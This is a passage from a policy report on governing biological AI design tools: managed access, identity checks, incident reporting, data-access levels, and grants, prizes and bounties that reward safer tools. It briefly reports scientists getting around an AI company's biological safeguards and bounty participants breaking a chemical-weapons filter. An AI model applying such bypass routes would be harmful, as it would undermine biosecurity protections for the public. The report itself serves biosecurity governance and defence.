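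Congress set the maximum civil penalty at $250,000 for a person and $500,000 for an organisation, before adjustments for inflation. Individuals can also face prosecution. Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?* describes a graduate student at the University of Connecticut who risked prison and large fines for keeping anthrax samples he should have destroyed. Under the U.S. Code, people refused access and organisations refused registration can ask for a review, which the "know your scientist" proposal does not guarantee.

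Hosts could copy the Federal Select Agent Program's named officials, regular inspections and right of review, but it would be much harder to inspect and report at the same rate. In 2024, the programme's inspectors made almost as many visits as there were registered organisations. In 2025, it issued 88% of its final inspection reports within its target of 30 working days. That is possible with 230 organisations and physical materials in known buildings, but a popular AI tool could have users at thousands of institutions.

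The programme's independence is also in question because the two departments that run it fund and conduct life sciences research. Texas A&M Bush School's *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority* (2025) calls for a separate agency that does neither. The same argument applies to a company that both sells access to a tool and decides who is too dangerous to use it.

### The effect on research

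Many scientists feared that the tighter rules would drive people away from studying dangerous pathogens. To test this, Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues counted papers on anthrax and Ebola from before and after 2002 (*Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, 2010). For comparison, they also counted papers on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium that the rules did not cover.

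The numbers of papers and authors grew, as did the network of collaborating organisations, and research did not become concentrated in a few large institutions. But authors left the regulated fields more quickly than before, and American work with foreign scientists declined in one part of anthrax research. According to *Pathogen Security*, the largest change was in the number of papers produced per million dollars of funding.

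| Subject | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella*, not regulated | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

The cost of a *Klebsiella* paper also rose by half, so the rules can't explain the whole increase. Relative to *Klebsiella*, the cost of a paper rose by a factor of about 3.7 for anthrax and 1.5 for Ebola. Even those figures probably overstate the effect of regulation. Funding for these pathogens jumped after the 2001 attacks, and *Pathogen Security* objects that the study did not consider what kind of research the money paid for. A million dollars spent on new facilities or animal experiments produces fewer papers than the same sum spent on cheaper work.

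For AI tools, this is a warning more about cost than about scientists leaving the field. Checking a user's identity costs far less than securing a laboratory, so most of the burden shouldn't carry over. Repeated approvals, delays and restrictions on foreign colleagues could, but hosts could limit them by making one approval valid for several similar tools.

### Privacy

A log of a scientist's requests can reveal an unpublished idea, a company's next drug or her interest in a politically sensitive subject. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees said that some researchers might refuse to identify themselves for fear of funding cuts or intimidation. Others said that foreign scientists might distrust a platform run by the US government.

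Universities could offer a partial solution by vouching for their researchers. The university could know the researcher's name while the host saw only a code, and the two could combine their records after a serious alert. An outside reviewer could approve each request to combine records and publish the number of requests. But a host can't check a code against a shared exclusion list, so the university would have to check the researcher's name. Hosts could also delete routine logs after a fixed period, though a short period would hamper investigators because an outbreak could happen years after someone designed the pathogen.

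### Researchers outside established institutions

Carter and Butchello warn that common signs of legitimacy favour rich, well-known institutions, especially over those in the Global South. An African scientist tracking an outbreak may have a better reason to use a tool than an American professor, but fewer publications and no affiliation with a well-known university. Requiring a certificate could put her at a further disadvantage. *Governing synthetic biology and artificial intelligence (AI) convergence* (Masisi, Amougou and colleagues, 2026) describes a shortage of trained inspectors in Africa, uneven laboratory accreditation and dependence on foreign digital platforms.

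Carter and Butchello reply that hosted tools can also give more people access, because users don't need powerful computers or the skill to install the software. They want flexible access criteria, and one interviewee wanted a person rather than software to judge applications. A regional health body could vouch for laboratories that a host in California doesn't know. Hosts or funders would need to pay for certification when a laboratory can't afford it.

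Feldman and colleagues argue that people without any affiliation have little reason to use tools that could design a pandemic pathogen. Requiring an affiliation is fair for the few most dangerous tools, provided that independent researchers can find a sponsor, but it would be excessive for ordinary protein models, which the NTI framework would leave open to everyone.

Blanket restrictions can also make misuse harder to spot. If honest scientists have to evade a rule to do their jobs, a host can no longer treat evasion as a strong sign of danger. The Congressional Research Service describes an Anthropic report on working scientists who got around the company's biological safeguards, including limits on access from certain regions. Anthropic did not claim that they intended harm.

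### Unreported accidents

People who report an accident may face an inspection, embarrassment or worse. In 2003 a plague researcher at Texas Tech University reported that 30 vials of bacteria were missing. The FBI investigated, and he received a two-year prison sentence, mostly for fraud over research contracts. Whether or not the prosecution was justified, the case gave other scientists a reason not to report problems.

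Incident reporting needs compulsory reports as well as a confidential hotline. Two federal watchdogs run confidential systems for reporting safety problems with select agents, but the Federal Select Agent Program mentions only one such report in 2024. Institutions file far more compulsory reports, including those on the 273 releases. A registry could require hosts and laboratories to report serious incidents, and could also accept confidential reports of near misses from individuals, as NASA does from pilots. Legal protection for companies that report incidents could also help.

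It also matters who may report. Government documents published by Judicial Watch (2022) show that 89 of the 158 releases reported in 2020 came from organisations not registered with the programme. Many were probably hospital laboratories that unexpectedly found a dangerous organism in a patient's sample. A registry that accepted reports only from approved users of high-risk AI tools would miss accidents at laboratories that had downloaded a tool or received a design from someone else.

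### Downloaded models

If the host refuses the researcher, she may be able to download a comparable tool. RFdiffusion3, which the University of Washington released in December 2025, is open source and about ten times faster than its predecessor, according to NTI. Feldman and colleagues say that their scheme works only if developers don't make the tools open source. They suggest that the government use funding conditions or export controls to keep the most capable tools on hosted servers.

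A host can still attract users to a tool that is already public by offering a faster and easier service, which funders could subsidise. Most honest scientists would probably accept a short registration in return. Someone planning an attack would not register, so the host's logs would mainly cover people with no harmful intent. The logs could still help investigators rule out suspects and could reveal accidents.

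Checks on laboratories don't depend on where a design came from. A biosafety officer can stop an unsafe experiment, and a cloud laboratory can refuse an unknown customer, even if the design came from a downloaded model. For the eight fully open-source tools that the Global Risk Index rated Red, funding inspections and accident reporting would therefore probably do more good than adding identity checks. Identity checks are most valuable for the next high-risk tool, if its developer introduces them before anyone outside the organization has a copy.

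## Grants, computing, data access and prizes that reward safer tools

The developer of the next high-risk tool will probably work at a university, where open release is the usual way to earn credit. Other scientists cite a model they can download and build on, and those citations help its developers win their next grant. Adding a safeguard takes staff time and earns the developers very little. Rewards are meant to change that by paying for precautions, which suits groups with too little money to fear a lawsuit.

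In the first hypothetical example, a safeguard that cost $200,000 a year was good value for society but worth only $10,000 a year to the developer. A yearly reward of just over $190,000 would make it worth building for the developer. But the payer has to make sure that the safeguard works and that the developer would not have built it without the reward.

### What discourages academic developers

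In *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, Rivera (2025) looks at these obstacles for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, an American research partnership. His recommendations are informed commentary that draws on informal interviews with ten people, including academics and policy specialists, rather than on a survey of developers.

He identifies cost as the biggest barrier to managed access. A group hosting its tool needs servers and someone to build and maintain the service, but it probably won't receive extra money or staff. Its scientists also have no particular skill in judging which applicants to trust. Hosting can also make the tool less useful, because researchers often want to train a model further on their own data, which usually requires the weights.

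Restricting access can also annoy other scientists. When *Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper in 2024 without the model's code, researchers complained to the editors that even the peer reviewers had not seen the code, and that a limit of ten predictions a day prevented a proper evaluation. They also warned that others would waste time recreating the model, as had happened with AlphaFold 2. Google DeepMind could withstand the criticism, but a little-known university group that restricted access might struggle to publish at all.

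Rivera concludes that managed access is not the right safeguard for current tools, because nobody has clearly defined which abilities are dangerous or how to test for them. He wants the government to do that first. This is a good argument against paying for safeguards on every protein model, but a weaker argument against paying for them on the few tools that an official assessment has already flagged.

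| Reward | Who pays | What the recipient must deliver | How the recipient could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant for safety work | Research funder | A tested safeguard | Relabel ordinary work as safety work |
| Free hosting | Funder or national laboratory | Managed access to the tool | Post the weights elsewhere as well |
| Restricted data | Government or other data holder | Agreed uses and limits on release | Use the data for a different project |
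| Prize | Government, charity or company | A result that passes a set test | Tune the tool to the test |
| Bounty | Developer or funder | A report of a flaw | Submit trivial flaws |
| Government purchasing | Public agency | A product that meets safety terms | Sell a safe version and release a riskier one |
| Publication credit | Journals and universities | A paper, with full access for reviewers | Cite safety to hide weak or valuable work |

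### Grants for safety work

In *Aligning innovation and security in AI-enabled biotechnology*, Aveggio, Carter and colleagues (2026) propose that funders treat biosecurity as essential infrastructure, with specific lines in research budgets for the staff, computing and laboratory materials it requires. Without a separate line, a group that is short of money will cut the safeguard before it cuts the research. They give no sums, and say that funders have yet to invest enough in biosafety and biosecurity.

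Some of the grant money would go to groups that didn't need it. If a funder gives 20 groups $150,000 each, or $3 million in total, and 12 of them would have added the safeguard anyway, it pays $375,000 for each of the eight extra safeguards. The funder could waste less by limiting the grants to high-concern tools and to groups that can't afford the work. It could also hold back part of each payment until an outside tester confirms that the safeguard works.

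The US military research agency DARPA has paid for safety features in the neighbouring field of gene editing. In 2017 its Safe Genes programme committed $65 million to seven teams to find ways to control, block or reverse editing, and the teams later published several methods of switching it off. The programme shows that good scientists will work on safety if a funder asks them to. But it paid specialists to invent controls, which is easier than persuading hundreds of ordinary laboratories to adopt them.

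Money for AI safety has mostly gone to general-purpose models. The AI Safety Fund, which several large AI companies and philanthropies set up in 2023 with more than $10 million, covers biosecurity but concentrates on frontier AI. A small grant programme for developers of high-concern biological tools would be a cheap experiment and would produce the first useful figures on what safeguards for these tools cost.

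### Free hosting and computing

Carter and Butchello ask funders to offer free or cheap hosting to developers who manage access properly. This removes the main cost that Rivera identifies, and a shared service should also be cheaper than many separate ones. For example, if 20 groups each spent $50,000 a year on servers and $100,000 on staff to host their own tool, the total would be $3 million a year. A shared platform with the same total server costs but only $500,000 in staff costs would come to $1.5 million, or $75,000 per tool.

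A good platform could also help developers earn credit. Carter and Butchello's interviewees suggested that it could make similar tools easy to compare, supply structured data for training and let developers track how people use their tools. A group could then report its number of users in a grant application, much as it reports citations now. Some hosting services also let users train a model further without seeing its weights, which would address one of the scientists' main objections.

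US national laboratories are obvious candidates to run such a platform. Staff at the laboratories in Carter and Butchello's case studies were confident they could host even very large biological models and handle the contracts and user checks. Rivera also recommends expanding the Department of Energy's laboratories for this purpose. International users may prefer another host, such as the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development. CEPI has committed to a platform that gives broad access to its biological AI tools, but Carter and Butchello report no costs or results for it.

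If a developer accepted free hosting and then posted the weights somewhere else, the funder could do little but end the subsidy. Free computing for training would give the funder more influence, because a group that needs a supercomputer has to accept the terms before any weights exist. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource pilot, run by the National Science Foundation with 12 other federal agencies and 26 outside partners, already connects researchers to computing and data. It could ask applicants with high-risk projects to agree on a release plan first. Groups that can train a tool for $10,000, as RoseTTAFold's developers could have, would have little reason to accept.

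### Projects that serve science and security together

Aveggio and colleagues think safety projects will attract more support if they also solve a problem that scientists care about. They propose four tests:

- **Challenge.** The project solves an existing problem in research.
- **Structure.** Its designers build in security from the start.
- **Approach.** Most users get easy access, with tighter limits only where the risk is higher.
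- **Community.** Scientists and security specialists work on it together.

They apply these tests to data sharing, records of how tools produce designs, and benchmarking (measuring tools on standard tasks). Benchmarking clearly passes the first test, because scientists struggle to tell which tools work best. ProteinGym, a public set of benchmarks, compares models that predict the effects of mutations. Rivera notes that GEMME, a small, simple model, ranked tenth of 72 on one ProteinGym measure, ahead of some much larger models. A laboratory that knew this could save a lot of computing time.

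Developers also compete for good scores voluntarily. In CASP, a regular competition that began in 1994, teams predict protein structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. The competition became famous when AlphaFold 2 won in 2020. Organisers could add a safety test to a benchmark that developers already want to enter, to gather safety information that few developers currently produce.

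Security is harder to build in, because a model's accuracy on ordinary proteins is a poor guide to how much it would help an attacker. Aveggio and colleagues suggest computer tests based on laboratory results, and cite work at NIST that used safe biological stand-ins. They also warn that detailed results could act as a "blueprint" by showing attackers which tool to choose. They would therefore publish general performance scores and share the sensitive ones only with vetted people.

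That solution weakens the incentive because a developer would get public credit for a powerful tool but none for a safe one. The benchmark could then speed up the race for performance and do little for safety. The organisers could partly fix this by keeping the score private but publishing whether a developer had taken the sensitive test and dealt with any problems. They would also need to test the version that the developer plans to release, since it could otherwise submit a weaker one. Benchmarking can therefore satisfy all four tests only if someone pays for a safety test that developers would not demand.

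### Why access to data gives funders influence

A developer can get computing power and code from many places, but new measurements of dangerous pathogens come from a few well-equipped laboratories. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) expects biological AI tools to keep relying on large datasets, because scientists don't fully understand the rules of biology. Whoever holds the data a developer needs can therefore set conditions for access to it.

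*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) proposes controls on a narrow set of new data. A companion paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), gives the details and sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels by how much they could help an AI model gain dangerous abilities.

| Level | Type of data | Main control |
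|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below | None, or optional monitoring |
| 1 | Sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs |
| 2 | Measurements of how viruses that could cause animal pandemics behave, such as which species they infect | Verified identity |
| 3 | Measurements of how viruses that infect humans spread, cause illness or resist treatment | Approval of each use, in a secure environment |
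| 4 | Data on variants of potential pandemic viruses that are more dangerous than the natural ones | Screening in advance, with the closest monitoring |

Almost all biological data would stay at level 0. The restrictions would affect about 1% of it, according to an estimate in a summary of an interview with Jassi Pannu, a co-author of the proposal, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*.

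For levels 3 and 4, researchers would work in a trusted research environment, where they bring their code to the data and only approved results can leave. Health researchers already use such systems, including OpenSAFELY in England, though not for training large AI models. The operator could stop researchers from removing the weights of a model trained on the most hazardous data. For other models, it could require safety tests before release. The data holder would then have a say over the finished tool as well as the data, even if the developer had no federal grant.

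The controls could also help developers who want to publish openly, because releasing a model's weights is less risky if nobody can easily get the data needed to restore its missing abilities. The controls would also give developers clearer rules. Pannu told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that developers currently have no expert-backed guidance on which data are dangerous, so some make their best guess and leave out viral data.

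Rivera recommends copying the access system of All of Us, a National Institutes of Health (NIH) programme that links volunteers' genomes to their medical histories. A university signs a contract taking responsibility for its users, who complete training, pass an exam and agree to a code of conduct. They request access once and describe each new project without applying again. In return, they get valuable data and cloud computing in the same place. A pathogen data service could offer the same terms and add limits on releasing models to the contract.

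### Objections to restricting data

Scientists who have used NIH's other controlled databases have reason to worry about delays. Bloomfield and colleagues report that NIH committees can take months to decide on access and that researchers have called some decisions arbitrary. Appeals are difficult or impossible. Bloomfield and colleagues propose that an independent Pathogen Data Board write clear rules, with guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal. The lead researcher would classify the data before collecting them, and a committee would check the classification. The rules would cover both private and publicly funded laboratories, and Congress would pay to build a secure platform that small laboratories could use.

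Like data filtering, the restrictions could slow vaccine research. Rivera adds that rich laboratories could get around them by generating their own data, while poorer ones could not. The restrictions also make oversight harder, because outsiders can't easily judge what a model has learned from data they can't see. *The time window before biological AI spreads* raises this problem for proprietary and state-controlled datasets.

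The science behind the levels is uncertain too. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that measurements of how viruses behave are especially important for dangerous abilities, but they acknowledge that several models predict from sequences alone how well viral variants will do. If such models improve enough, limits on the higher levels would achieve much less, and the framework would need revision.

The proposal covers only new data, so it would not affect the viral genomes that are already public. Its value will grow slowly, as new data become more useful than old, and only if other countries adopt similar rules.

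Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on data about a pathogen causing a significant outbreak, when fast sharing could save many lives. This exception is necessary, but data published during an outbreak would stay public after it ended. The exception also has to take effect within hours or days, which would be difficult if a committee had to meet first.

### Prizes and bounties

Aveggio and colleagues suggest prizes that give equal weight to innovation and security. A prize works best when judges can recognise success but don't know who will achieve it. For instance, a funder could offer $2 million for a safeguard on an open-weight model that expert testers fail to undo within six months. That would be better than rewarding the best written safety plan, which a group could produce without building anything.

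Prizes pay only after the work is done, which is a problem for small groups. If ten equally good teams compete for $2 million, each wins $200,000 on average. A team that needs to spend $300,000 won't enter for the money alone, and may not have $300,000 to risk. The funder could pay finalists' costs and offer a smaller prize at the end. Honours can also help. iGEM, an annual student competition in synthetic biology, gives an award for safety and security work.

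AI companies have already tried bounties, which pay people for finding flaws. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack software meant to block questions about chemical weapons. The company said that 339 people took part and spent an estimated 3,700 hours. Four got through all eight levels, and Anthropic paid $55,000 in total. OpenAI has run similar programmes for biology, with a top payment of $25,000. The companies got far more testing than their own staff could have done, for modest sums.

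Bounties suit hosted tools better than open-weight ones, because developers can't fix copies that people have already downloaded. Testers need strict secrecy rules and harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, or the programme could pay people to discover dangerous information. University groups couldn't afford many $55,000 payouts, so a funder would have to run a shared programme and check that reported flaws were serious before paying.

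### Government purchasing

A government can also reward safety by buying only from developers that meet its terms. SecureBio, for example, has proposed requiring biological testing of any AI model that the federal government buys. This could influence large AI companies, which want government contracts, but most biological AI tools are free, so their developers would lose no sales by skipping the tests.

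Governments could instead promise to buy a product that does not exist yet. In 2009 donors committed $1.5 billion to help buy pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries, provided the vaccines met certain standards. By 2020 companies had developed three such vaccines, and more than 150 million children had received one. Two of the vaccines were already well advanced when donors made the promise, so it is hard to tell how much development it caused. A similar commitment could pay for a hosted tool that predicts how flu viruses will change, if the tool passed a performance test and a safety test.

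The contract would have to cover every version of the tool. Otherwise, a company could sell the government a well-protected service and give everyone else a downloadable version without safeguards. The contract should also be simple enough for a university group to bid on, since complicated purchasing rules favour companies with lawyers.

### Publication credit

Journals often discourage safeguards, though they could reward them at little cost. Carter and Butchello found that most scientific journals and many funders require authors to make data and tools openly available. Several of their interviewees had to negotiate with publishers over what they could hold back. The national laboratory group that restricts access to its detailed model of American epidemics found very few journals willing to publish its results.

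A journal could treat a model under managed access as available, provided that reviewers can examine the whole model and other scientists can apply to use it. *Science* has already accepted restricted access at least once, when it published the Microsoft study of AI-redesigned toxins even though its authors restricted some of the data and software. One participant in Carter and Butchello's project suggested that journals set up or support platforms for the tools they publish.

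Developers could abuse the exception by citing safety when they want to protect a commercial product or hide a weak result. A biosecurity reviewer should therefore confirm that the restriction is necessary and no wider than it needs to be. The AlphaFold 3 paper would have been much easier to review if the journal had insisted that reviewers get private access to the code.

Managed access can also protect scientific credit. A small foundation in Carter and Butchello's case studies shares new datasets only with approved partners for a limited period, so that the scientists who produced the data have time to publish or apply for a patent first. A dataset's creators might accept biosecurity checks more readily if the same system stopped rivals from publishing before them. Universities could add to the reward by counting hosted tools and shared datasets in promotion decisions.

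### Investing in public benefit

In *Governance strategies for biological AI* (2025), Lu and Lewis argue that policy should do more than limit risk. They object that calling biological AI "dual-use" leads policymakers to ask how to prevent the worst harms with the least damage to innovation. That question leaves out benefits that companies have too little financial reason to pursue even without regulation, such as new antibiotics and treatments for extremely rare diseases. They want governments to pay for these directly.

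One proposed national project would sequence the plants, animals and other life on American public land to train AI models, and another would create a shared "Web of Biological Data". Other proposals would have governments train more people in both biology and computer science, and offer central testing so that each developer doesn't have to design its own. Governments could then require developers to take the tests. This order makes sense because a university group is more likely to accept a testing requirement if it can already meet it for free.

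Funding beneficial uses doesn't automatically make tools safer, and more capable tools can be more dangerous. Lu and Lewis describe MegaSyn, a drug discovery model that generated more than 40,000 potentially toxic molecules after its developers altered it to test the danger. A grant for antibiotic design would need to include money and terms specifically for safeguards, or the researchers would have the same reasons to skip them as they did without the grant.

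New public projects are a good place to set those terms, since their developers and data holders haven't released anything yet. Even the plan to sequence life on public land would raise the issue, because samples from wild animals also contain animal viruses. Under Bloomfield and colleagues' scheme, those viral sequences would fall under level 1 while nearly everything else stayed open. The project's managers would need to separate the viral sequences from the rest before publishing the first batch.
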